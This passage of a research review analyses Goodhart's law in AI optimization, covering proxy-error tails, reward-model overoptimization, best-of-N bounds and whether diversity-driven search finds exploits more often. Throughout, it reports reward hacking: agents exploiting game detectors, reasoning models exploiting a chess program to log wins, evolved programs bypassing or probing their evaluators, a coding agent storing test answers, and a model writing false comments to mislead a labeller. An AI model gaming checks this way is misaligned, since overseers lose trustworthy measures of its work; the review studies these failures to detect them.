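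When the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. If the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1. If the error's tail is heavier, the correlation becomes negative, though perhaps only under extreme selection. In one example, where the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the goal's, strong Goodhart appeared only when selection kept about one solution in four million. With a bounded goal and the same amount of error, it can appear when selection keeps around one in 256.

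### Errors that depend on the goal

With an independent error and a bounded goal, even extreme selection does about as well as choosing at random. Selection can do worse than that only if the error depends on the goal. This is plausible for exploits, which combine a large error with a low goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal value falls without limit as selection increases. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, so the proxy looks equally reliable everywhere. But worse solutions have heavier-tailed errors, so these solutions eventually dominate the top scores.

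They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose proxy underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape a user's preferences. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a goal value of 986, while the best available goal value was 56,539.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence more systematically. In their first case, the goal and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. When selection keeps only solutions that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal value is approximately

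m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which makes the formula positive whatever the covariance c. The expected goal value therefore keeps rising even as its correlation with the score weakens, which they call benign Goodhart. The formula is negative only if c is below −a. In that case, the proxy and the goal are also negatively correlated among ordinary solutions, so a designer who checked would reject the proxy.

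In their second case, the goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and solutions with low goal values tend to have larger errors. Across all solutions, the error follows a power law with density proportional to 1/x^b. The expected goal value above a high threshold m is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error. With η = 1 and m = 10, it is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. The lighter tail (b = 4) gives the lower expected goal value because, in this construction, an error of a given size then requires a lower goal value. The weight of the tail alone therefore does not predict how badly selection will fail.

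Maier and colleagues use these results to argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimization. A designer who cannot write down the goal cannot measure the error's tail either, and the error can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Their argument justifies caution, but uncertainty about the tail is not evidence that it is heavy. They also claim that strong Goodhart is avoided only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal, which is too strict. A goal that cannot exceed 1 has no tail, yet further selection is not harmful when the error is normal or exponential.

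A fall in goal value does not require a heavy tail either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents in environments with finitely many states and actions, such as small grids. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, optimizing a proxy reward harder first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In their geometric explanation, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and an agent that follows the proxy moves through the solid until it hits a face. It must then slide along the face, and this new direction can reduce the true reward. As in the disc example, the true reward falls because of the limits on what is possible.

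### Probability and reachable space

The tail theorems describe what happens when high scorers are selected from a base distribution. A search that rewards difference changes that distribution before selection. Maier and colleagues recognize that the distribution of trained models depends on the training algorithm. However, none of the three papers analyses a search for novelty, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

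Suppose that two proxies each overrate one ordinary solution in a million by 10 points and are otherwise perfect. With the first, all the overrated solutions share one behaviour. With the second, they are spread over 1,000 behaviours, each with a base probability of one in a billion. If the goal values are the same in both cases, the tail theorems apply identically to both proxies. A search that samples 10,000 behaviours evenly would find them very different:

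| Overrated solutions expected in 100,000 evaluations | Ordinary sampling | Even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One flawed behaviour | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 flawed behaviours | 0.1 | 10,000 |

When a search covers the reachable space evenly, how often it meets large proxy errors depends on how much of the space has them, not on how probable the solutions there were. A proxy whose errors have a thin tail among ordinary solutions can still be badly wrong over most of the space. Conversely, a heavy tail could come from a few behaviours that even coverage rarely samples.

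The engineer who used M = s as a proxy for a true value of s − 0.01s³ made tiny errors among ordinary solutions but large ones over much of the reachable space. If ordinary values of s are standard normal, the average size of the error is 0.016. If a search covers the range from −10 to 10 evenly, the average is 2.5, more than 150 times as large. The proxy underrates solutions when s is negative, but it overrates them when s is positive, and that half of the errors could produce exploits.

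The error in this example grows with distance because the proxy lacks a cubic term. An error that has the same distribution everywhere would be no larger in unusual regions, even if that distribution had a heavy tail. A proxy's design determines whether its errors grow with distance, so the assumption that they do needs testing on real proxies.

### Reward models

Reward models are a natural test because they learn from a limited set of examples. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an early study of models from the GPT-3 family, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the goal, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. Then they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling,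 which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

In both cases the goal score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, it followed the formula

d · (α − β · d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their goal scores fell less steeply.

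Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because under that model each extra point of proxy score adds Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)) points of expected goal value, which is never negative. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy might keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helped. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not measure how far the answers were from the training distribution, and they noted that a different kind of noise could also have contributed.

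#### Coverage in best-of-N sampling

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how far best-of-N sampling can fall short of an ideal policy. It depends on coverage, which here means how much probability the original model gives to good answers, not how many cells of an archive a search has filled. They measure it with a coefficient C. If the ideal policy always gives one particular answer, and the original model produces that answer once in 100 attempts, C is 100. With true rewards between 0 and 1, and N large enough compared with C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

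C · ln(1/ε) / N + ε · √N,

where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on the original model's answers. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is likelier to include a good answer. The second grows, because a larger sample is also likelier to include one that the proxy overrates.

Suppose ε is 0.01, so the mean squared error is 0.0001. Even with an error this small, the proxy can be wrong by the full length of the scale on one answer in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 answers has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such answer, and if the proxy gives it the top score, best-of-N returns it. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall grows with √N in some problems, and their proof relies on improbable answers of this kind.

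More varied sampling could affect both terms. If it made good answers more common, C would fall and a smaller N would be enough. But the designer measured ε on the original model's answers. If the new sampler produced the fully overrated answers once in 100 attempts, ε would rise from 0.01 to 0.1, making the second term ten times as large. Huang and colleagues did not test such a sampler. Their remedy works in the opposite direction, by limiting how far selection can raise any answer's probability, much as a quantilizer does, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

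Overoptimization can also occur when every score distribution is normal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers with mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with N and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

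N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a difference of 1 between the means and σ_c = 1, this is about 260 for σ_w = 1.3 but only 7 for σ_w = 1.5. The fall would come earlier if pressure for diversity widened the spread of scores more among wrong answers than among correct ones, and later if it did the opposite.

This kind of tail can be measured when answers can be labelled right or wrong, so the pessimism of Maier and colleagues does not apply to every task. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses labelled outcomes to separate whether the highest-scoring answers eventually get worse from the sample size at which this starts to matter. A proxy whose highest-scoring answers eventually get worse can still be safe at the sample size a designer will use.

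Other results are more favorable to best-of-N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids the most catastrophic form of Goodhart's law under some heavy-tailed rewards, because sampling N answers moves the result only a distance of about ln N from the original model. That protection would not necessarily extend to a search that also changes which answers it samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal under mild conditions when judged by win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer is the better one. However, win rate doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers are, so there could be a few very large gaps even when the win rate is high.

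#### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If a proxy's errors are larger on unfamiliar answers, penalizing unfamiliarity should reduce the damage from selection. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this in *From Curiosity to Caution* by turning an exploration bonus into a penalty. They trained a small network on typical answers to predict a reward model's internal features for those answers. As in Random Network Distillation, the prediction error is larger on unfamiliar inputs, but the method subtracts it from the score instead of adding it.

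They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a harder set of mixed reasoning tasks, BigBench-Hard. They trained the familiarity network only on GSM8K:

| Answer selected by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
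|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Selecting by reward alone performed much worse at large N, and the penalty prevented most of that decline on GSM8K. On the harder tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best. These results are the most direct evidence here that a proxy's errors are concentrated on unusual solutions.

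The type of unfamiliarity matters. When Yu and colleagues measured it with the features of a randomly initialized network, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 reached at most 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent when they used the reward model's own features. So unfamiliarity in arbitrary features is a weak guide to where the proxy fails. A search that rewards arbitrary differences may therefore not reach many of the proxy's large errors, while one that rewards differences in the features the proxy relies on might reach more.

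A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the familiarity network may partly have learned to recognize the format of a good answer. For one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom. For another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer that followed the format from near the bottom to the top. Yu and colleagues also tested a penalty on unfamiliar answers rather than a search that favored them, so the effect of a novelty bonus on the gap is still an inference.

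### Rules and exact verifiers

Some proxies stay accurate far from ordinary cases because they directly test the property the designer wants. If the goal is a valid proof of a stated theorem, a correct proof checker is as reliable on a bizarre proof as on a familiar one. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the term that grows with N shrinks to zero as the proxy's error does, so a search with an exact verifier can safely take any number of samples. Diversity then helps the search find solutions without creating a gap between proxy and goal.

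A hand-written rule has this advantage only if it captures the whole goal and correctly detects what happened. The rule that detected the Oracle in NetHack worked until the agent hallucinated. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a chess engine. The models often registered wins by exploiting flaws in the program that ran the game. The rules of chess define a win exactly, but the program's record of a win was a proxy. Unit tests have a similar weakness because a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs.

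Even a verifier that is equally reliable everywhere can return more bad solutions from unusual regions. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and 0.1 percent of wrong ones. If 10 percent of the candidates in a region are correct, fewer than 1 percent of the accepted solutions are wrong. If only one candidate in 10,000 is correct, about 91 percent of the accepted solutions are wrong.

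## Whether diverse search finds exploits more often

Large errors in unusual regions do no harm if a search never reaches them. We therefore need separate evidence on the exploit rate, meaning the share of runs that keep at least one exploit. The best evidence would come from running the same search on the same flawed proxy, with and without a reward for diversity. Most published studies also change something else or count something other than runs, so what each study held constant matters as much as its result.

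### The hallucinated Oracle

The NetHack agent that earned its reward by hallucinating the Oracle came from an experiment with several comparison agents, which makes it more informative than most anecdotes. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, wanted to give an agent some common sense about the game without writing rules by hand. They did this in three steps:

1. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens", and asked which message suggested better play.
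2. They trained a small network on a dataset of 500,000 such pairs, so that it could give any message a score r.
3. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the task's own reward and an extra reward based on r.

The extra reward for a message was

r / N³,

where N is the number of times the message had appeared in the current game. Messages with scores below the median earned nothing. A message is worth an eighth as much on its second appearance as on its first, and a twenty-seventh as much on its third. The term encourages variety within a game, but the count starts again with each new game, so the agent loses nothing by repeating the same plan every time. Random Network Distillation (RND) is different because its bonus also shrinks for states that the agent visited in earlier games.

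Reaching the Oracle earned 50 points. The task reward had a weight of 10 and the extra reward a weight of 0.1, so reaching the Oracle was worth 500, while a message that scored two standard deviations above average was worth 0.2. The task reward therefore dominated once the agent had any way of triggering it, and the extra reward mattered mainly for helping the agent find one.

The trick was difficult to reach. The agent had to survive thousands of turns before it met a yellow mould to eat. It then had to stop attacking, because the trick worked only if a monster stayed alive nearby.

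Klissarov and colleagues trained all the agents with the same learning algorithm, and tuned the weight of each rival bonus separately. The table shows what happened when each extra reward was added to the task reward:

| Extra reward | Result on the Oracle task |
|---|---|
| None | Did not find the hallucination trick |
| RND, NovelD or E3B (three novelty bonuses) | No meaningful progress |
| The same value for every message | No meaningful progress |
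| Language model's preferences | About 30 percent success, almost always without leaving the first level |
| Language model's preferences, reworded prompt | Learned to go down the dungeon to the Oracle |

#### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition" because two rewards that each produce aligned behaviour on their own produce misaligned behaviour when an agent optimizes their sum. The extra reward alone gave the agent no reason to hallucinate an Oracle, since it depended only on messages. The task reward did give it a reason, but the agent found the trick only when the two rewards were combined.

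This description is accurate, but it makes the task reward sound better than it was. The program that detected the Oracle had the flaw from the start. An agent trained on the task reward alone behaved acceptably because it almost never received it and so learned very little about the task. The extra reward made the agent competent enough to reach the flaw.

The same kind of extra reward made another undesirable behaviour less common. On a separate task, where the aim was a high game score, agents trained on the score killed their own pet 99.4 percent of the time, which earns points and stops the pet from taking the player's later kills. Agents trained on the language model's preferences killed the pet 33.4 percent of the time and still scored higher. The lower rate is probably due more to the preferences than to the count, because messages about attacking a pet were among the language model's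 least preferred.

#### What the novelty term contributed

Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent on N only in the score task. Performance held up over a wide range of values. With an exponent of zero, which removes the count, the agent got stuck in loops, pursuing armour and weapons that it could not use with its available actions. In that task, the count therefore stopped the agent from exploiting the extra reward. It is unknown whether the agent needed the count to discover the hallucination trick.

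The other comparisons suggest that the count alone was not enough. When every message had the same value, an agent had little except variety to pursue and made no meaningful progress. Rewording the prompt changed the preferences but not the count, and the agent then learned the intended solution. The solution an agent found depended on which messages the language model favoured.

An agent that explored more effectively found an exploit that earlier methods had missed, as the first view predicts. But agents using any of three novelty bonuses did not find it, which counts against the idea that novelty itself leads a search to exploits. Their failure is weak evidence that novelty is safe, because they did not reach the real Oracle either, and an agent that can't earn a reward by any route will have an exploit rate of zero however flawed the reward is.

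Klissarov and colleagues (2023) report a success rate of about 30 percent for the experiment, while Dharna and colleagues report 40 percent, citing a 2024 version of the work. Neither explains the difference, which may reflect later results. The 2023 figure is safer to use with the comparisons above because it comes from the same experiments. Both figures are shares of games played by trained agents, whereas the rate of exploits is a share of training runs. If every run had learned the trick and used it successfully in 30 percent of its games, the rate of exploits would be 100 percent.

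### Crafting without making anything

OpenAI researchers built a Minecraft agent that allows a comparison between a broad and a narrow starting point. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers first trained a model to imitate people in many online gameplay videos. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks such as getting a diamond, which requires a long chain of tools and materials.

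The reward function could count an item as obtained when the player had not crafted it. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory but can't be used. An agent that started from the broad model learned to do this with a crafting table. Without a real table, it could not make even a wooden pickaxe, one of the easier tools. An agent that started from an "early-game model", which had imitated only the first few minutes of human play, avoided this problem.

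The researchers hypothesized that the early-game model was more likely to carry out the basic steps correctly. People reliably make real tables and tools in the opening minutes, so an agent that imitates them soon uses those tools and earns larger rewards. If it later finds the false item, it would lose more reward than it gained by taking the shortcut.

The same exploit can be better or worse than the honest task, depending on how well the agent can already do that task. Suppose a false table always earns 1 point and leads to no further points. An attempt at a real table succeeds half the time, and a success earns 1 point and has a probability p of leading to another 10. The attempt is worth 0.5 × (1 + 10p) points on average. That is 0.75 points if p is 5 percent, so the false table is better, but 1.5 points if p is 20 percent, so the real table is better.

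This case supports the idea that staying close to a trusted set of examples limits exploits. It is weaker evidence about diversity, because neither agent was rewarded for being different. The narrower model was also better at the relevant skill, so the experiment does not separate the effect of breadth from that of competence. Dharna and colleagues do not report the number of runs.

If the researchers' explanation is right, more exploration could sometimes lower the rate of exploits. A search that follows immediate reward gets stuck on the false table, much as it does in the dead end beside the exit of a deceptive maze. *SAGE* (2025) describes a similar problem in a system that rewrites search queries. The agent learned to copy the user's query unchanged, which scored well enough to keep it from trying anything better. The researchers penalized exact copies and prompted the agent to try alternatives.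 They describe this as forcing exploration, but the penalty applied to one exploit they already knew about. A general reward for difference would have to steer the search away from an exploit without that knowledge, and could steer it into another exploit.

### Searching for faults on purpose

Software testers often want a search to find flaws, so they have reason to compare how many each method finds. Two studies that make this comparison help separate the number of flaws from their variety.

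#### Shots that beat the goalie

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking player to score as often as possible. A way of scoring that works too reliably may be an exploit of the goalie.

With no reward for variety, 20 training runs of the attacker from different random starting conditions produced only two kinds of shot. Nine runs ended with a shot from the left of the goal, and 11 with a backhand from the right.

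Their method, RAID, trains agents one after another. Once an agent settles on a strategy, RAID records the agent's shooting position and type of shot. Later agents earn nothing for goals scored with that type of shot from within 2 metres of that position. Two RAID experiments found both of the original strategies and eight more. When the researchers first showed RAID's results to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had found by hand.

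The comparison did not give both methods the same total computing time, but the difference was probably too small to explain the result. Ten rounds of RAID took 14 hours. The 20 ordinary runs took 16 to 152 minutes each, or about 8 to 48 hours in total.

RAID clearly increased the variety of strong strategies. Whether it also increased the rate of exploits depends on which strategies counted as exploits, which the company kept secret to avoid helping players cheat. If both of the original strategies were exploits, every ordinary run had already found one, so RAID could add only variety. If only one was, about half of ordinary runs had found an exploit. If neither was, no ordinary run had found one, and RAID raised the rate substantially.

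The answer also depends on whether developers repair the flaws they find. Fuchs and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning would probably find more exploits after developers fixed the first ones. This would require a repair and a new training run each time, whereas RAID finds several exploits before any repair. Over many rounds of repair, the two methods might find many of the same exploits, as the second view predicts.

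RAID's two experiments produced mostly similar strategies, but each found some that the other missed. In the longer experiment, 11 of the 30 rounds, mostly towards the end, failed to reach the minimum scoring rate of 10 percent, so excluding known strategies eventually stopped helping. The researchers warn that an exploit's failure to reappear after a repair does not show that the repair worked.

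#### Starting conditions that make an agent fail

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) took agents already trained on three tasks and searched for starting conditions in which they failed. They gave every method the same budget of 5,000 tests and repeated each experiment ten times. The baseline was random testing, which corresponds to ordinary sampling.

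One task was to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), one was to walk over obstacles on two legs (Bipedal Walker), and one was to drive a taxi around a grid. MAP-Elites looked for starting conditions that gave the agent a low reward, within each kind of behaviour. Novelty search looked only for new behaviour. The table gives the difference from random testing:

| Task | Faults, MAP-Elites | Faults, novelty search | Kinds of faulty behaviour, MAP-Elites | Kinds of faulty behaviour, novelty search |
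|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Lunar Lander | Up to +206% | Up to +152% | +189% | +138% |
| Taxi | Up to +12% | −23% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

MAP-Elites found more faults on all three tasks, but clearly more kinds of fault on only one. This contradicts a simple version of the second view, in which diversity changes the kinds of fault found but not their number.

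MAP-Elites had an advantage, however, because it selected directly for low reward, which is closely related to failure. Novelty search didn't, so it better indicates what diversity does by itself. Its results were mixed and depended heavily on the descriptor. With four pairs of traits on the walking task, novelty search found anywhere from about 20 percent fewer faults than random testing to 90 percent more, while MAP-Elites consistently found between 11.5 and 30 percent more.

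These results are good evidence that diversity-driven search can reach failures that ordinary sampling finds less often. They are less useful for comparing that search with ordinary optimization, because Mazouni and colleagues did not include a search that only minimized reward. The faults were also failures of a trained agent, not solutions that a flawed proxy overrated. A search for exploits would have to find failures that also score high on the proxy.

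### Systems that evolve programs

Some recent systems, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, use a language model to write and improve programs. The model proposes a program, an automatic evaluator scores it, and the system keeps promising programs for the model to edit again. OpenEvolve is a public version of the same idea. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes two ways OpenEvolve maintains variety. OpenEvolve gives the model examples from a MAP-Elites grid of earlier programs, and it runs several separate populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange high-scoring programs.

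These systems often exploit their evaluators. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to look for ways to shrink a language model's working memory without hurting its performance. In an early experiment, two of the four runs scored exactly the same as the uncompressed memory. Their programs left out the step that selects which entries to keep, so they compressed nothing, and the evaluator did not check whether they had. A later run produced a second exploit by changing code that was supposed to stay fixed.

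*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a more elaborate exploit on Cloudcast, a data-transfer planning task. The program searched the running code for the evaluator's own functions, then tried to use them to test several plans and return the best. Genuine solutions reached about 0.01 and exploits usually exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This cutoff would miss any exploit with an ordinary score.

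Neither report compares runs with and without the parts that maintain diversity. The searches that found the exploits selected for high scores and also kept diverse programs, so either the selection or the diversity could have been responsible.

#### Evolution against independent sampling

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They analysed 600 runs, 40 by each of three systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on each of five tasks. As a baseline, the same language model wrote 8,000 programs for each task without seeing any earlier attempts. They compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and reran the best programs to check whether they did the whole task.

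On one task, the program had to schedule 300 transactions. The best program from AdaEvolve scored about five times as high as the baseline by scheduling only three of them. The table shows how the best result from each system compared with independent sampling before and after the researchers removed exploits:

| System and task | Ratio before removal | Ratio after removal |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve, transaction scheduling | 5.06 | 1.02 |
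| OpenEvolve, transaction scheduling | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX, transaction scheduling | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| EvoX, Cloudcast | 1.08 | 1.05 |

Independent sampling with the same resources probably missed the exploit that evolution found, since a baseline with the same inflated score would have brought the ratio close to 1 instead of 5.06. Unlike independent sampling, evolution builds on programs that score well and keeps a varied collection of programs. The experiment can't show which of these differences led to the exploit.

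The three systems did not differ consistently either. All 40 of EvoX's winning programs on the scheduling task were genuine, but EvoX kept an exploit on Cloudcast, where the simulator accepted false information about the network. In three of the other 80 scheduling runs, exploits filled the top of the archive. If three in 80 were the true rate for every system, EvoX would have had about a 22 percent chance of having no such run among its 40.

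Selection helped exploits spread once a system had found them. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, although their code differed. A system that measured diversity by the text of the code would have counted them as 69 different solutions. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one overrated program can dominate the choice of parents. To prevent this, its system has a second language-model agent inspect each successful program and exclude suspected exploits from becoming parents.

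Islands might slow this spread, but they don't necessarily make the system less likely to find an exploit. If every new program has the same small chance of containing one, the chance of finding at least one depends on how many programs the system generates, not on how it divides them among islands. If islands then exchange their highest-scoring programs, a successful exploit would spread from one island to the others.

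#### Changing the search while keeping the proxy

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports a more direct test of novelty. Its system rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones, and it performed much better on a circle-packing problem with this filter than without it. This is the right kind of comparison, but the researchers measured scores, not exploits. The task may also have offered few opportunities for exploits, since the version that Oved and colleagues used checks that each packing is valid. They note that *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* varied the parts of such systems at matched budgets but did not inspect the resulting programs for exploits.

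*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured proxy failure while changing how the search branches. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The difference between the two pass rates measured how far the visible tests overstated a program's quality.

The researchers compared a search that explores several branches with two that follow a single chain of revisions. One of the single-chain methods returns the last program, and the other keeps the best program so far. No method consistently produced the largest gap between visible and hidden results. With the agent Codex, keeping the best program so far produced the largest gap, and with OpenCode, the branching search did. With Claude Code, all three methods had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points.

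This fits the second view, but a search can branch without rewarding difference, and this one still expanded whichever program scored highest. The measure also includes ordinary mistakes. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored answers to the visible tests, which is clearly an exploit, but an agent that tried and failed to make its features work together would also do worse on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues found larger differences for weaker models, which suggests that lack of ability explains some of them.

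#### Exploiting the measure of diversity

An archive can also add a new target for exploitation. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, which uses one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle requires. The labels determine where a puzzle goes in an archive based on MAP-Elites. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that falsely described its code as requiring sophisticated skills. The second model labeled the code according to these comments, and most of the archive filled with irrelevant code under false labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the second model.

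As with the Pokémon agent that exploited its novelty bonus, the flaw was in how the search measured difference, not in the score, so such cases should be counted separately.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have put a known loophole in a proxy, run searches with and without diversity pressure on an equal budget, and counted how many runs end in an exploit. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) has some of these features. It compares reward functions chosen by CMA-ES, a standard optimizer, with those chosen by random search on the same budget, then tests the chosen reward against an exploit that was absent during selection. But neither method rewards difference, so the comparison does not test the effect of diversity.

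An experiment that did compare them would have to define an equal budget carefully. Oved and colleagues found that one program from an evolutionary system used about 5.7 times as many tokens as one independent sample, because the language model also had to read earlier programs. Suppose every program from either method has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an exploit. With 8,000 programs each, both methods would find an exploit in about 55 percent of runs. With the tokens the evolutionary method needs for 8,000 programs, independent sampling could produce 45,600 and would find an exploit in about 99 percent of runs. The evolutionary method would then look much safer, although each of its programs was just as likely to contain an exploit.

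The experiment would also need enough runs. At the usual 5 percent significance level, and with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, it would take about 13 runs per method to detect a rise in the exploit rate from 10 to 55 percent, and about 200 to detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent. With 40 runs per method, as in Oved and colleagues' study, the smallest rise the experiment could reliably detect is from 10 to about 35 percent.

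## Whether the exploits it finds are worse

Two searches could find exploits equally often and still differ in how much harm those exploits do. Severity is the gap between the proxy score and the goal value at the solution someone keeps. If people use the whole archive, the share of entries whose proxy scores overstate their goal value also matters.

The gap at the top scorer and the average gap across the archive can rank the same two cases differently. Suppose the proxy rates 999 of an archive's 1,000 entries correctly but gives the other one the top score of 100 when it is worth nothing. A designer who uses only the top scorer faces a gap of 100, while one who uses every entry faces an average gap of 0.1. If the proxy instead overrated every entry by 10 points, both designers would face a gap of 10.

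### Rainbow Teaming

Developers red-team a language model by searching for inputs that make it respond unsafely. Rainbow Teaming automates part of this work with MAP-Elites. It aims to collect many different weaknesses, so its output is the whole archive. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the Rainbow Teaming researchers. In the first version, a reward model classified the target model's responses as safe or unsafe, and the fitness score was the probability it gave to "unsafe".

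The search found inputs that worked, but its mutations also produced some so unusual that the evaluator classified safe responses to them as unsafe. Because those inputs scored well, the search favoured them, and the archive filled with entries that exposed no weakness.

An input that draws a safe response has no value for this purpose, so the gap is close to its maximum when the evaluator is almost certain that the response was unsafe. Samvelyan gives no scores and doesn't say exactly what share of the archive was affected, but his account makes clear that the problem was widespread. The case also fits extremal Goodhart better than most, because he attributes the errors to inputs outside the evaluator's training distribution.

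The account is weaker evidence about diversity because it mentions no search without diversity for comparison, and MAP-Elites selected for the evaluator's score in every cell. The language model that turned every story into a wedding party shows that optimizing against a reward model can produce exploits this extreme without any search for diversity. The archive probably did increase the number of bad entries. If a flaw raises the score of almost any input, inputs that exploit it can win every cell, whereas a search for a single best input would return one bad result.

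The researchers then replaced the score with a judge that compares candidates. The judge proved harder to exploit, possibly because a comparison gives no entry a lasting advantage. With a fixed score, a false success that outscores every real one keeps its cell permanently.

Suppose instead that a judge compares each new input with the cell's current occupant and correctly prefers a real success to a false one 90 percent of the time. If half of the inputs are real successes and half are false, the cell holds a real success 90 percent of the time in the long run. If false successes are ten times as common as real ones, it still holds a real success 47 percent of the time. This advantage disappears if the judge makes the same mistake every time, because a false success that it always prefers is as hard to replace as one with an unbeatable score.

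### Images that fool classifiers

An older experiment measured both the proxy scores and the share of the archive. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to get high confidence scores from two image classifiers. One was trained on the MNIST dataset to recognize handwritten digits. The other was AlexNet, a 2012 design trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

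The experiment used MAP-Elites with one cell for each class. The classifier gave every new image a confidence score for every class, and the image replaced the current champion of any class in which it scored higher. Each cell therefore had its own proxy, whereas in MAP-Elites all cells usually share one score and a separate descriptor determines where a solution belongs.

The researchers also compared two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, evolution changed each pixel separately. In the pattern encoding, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which made symmetry and repetition more likely. The table gives the median confidence of the champions:

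| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Pattern | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Pattern | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People could not recognize the objects in the images that the classifiers' labels named. If the goal is an image people would recognize, these images had almost no goal value, and many of the gaps between score and goal value were nearly as large as the scale allows. The images' median score of 88.11 percent was similar to that of real photographs, so a designer could not have told the two apart by their scores.

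A single figure for severity can mislead, as the direct encoding on ImageNet shows. Its median confidence was low, so most of the archive was only mildly overrated, but 45 of the 1,000 classes had champions with at least 99 percent confidence. A designer who took the top scorer would have chosen one of the worst exploits, although few in the archive were that severe.

#### What MAP-Elites changed

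Both encodings used the same algorithm and the same classes, so diversity pressure cannot explain why one median was four times the other. The kinds of images each encoding could easily produce made a large difference to how severe the exploits were. People had used the pattern encoding on Picbreeder to breed pictures that both they and the ImageNet classifier recognized. The search could therefore have produced recognizable images too, but the score did not require them.

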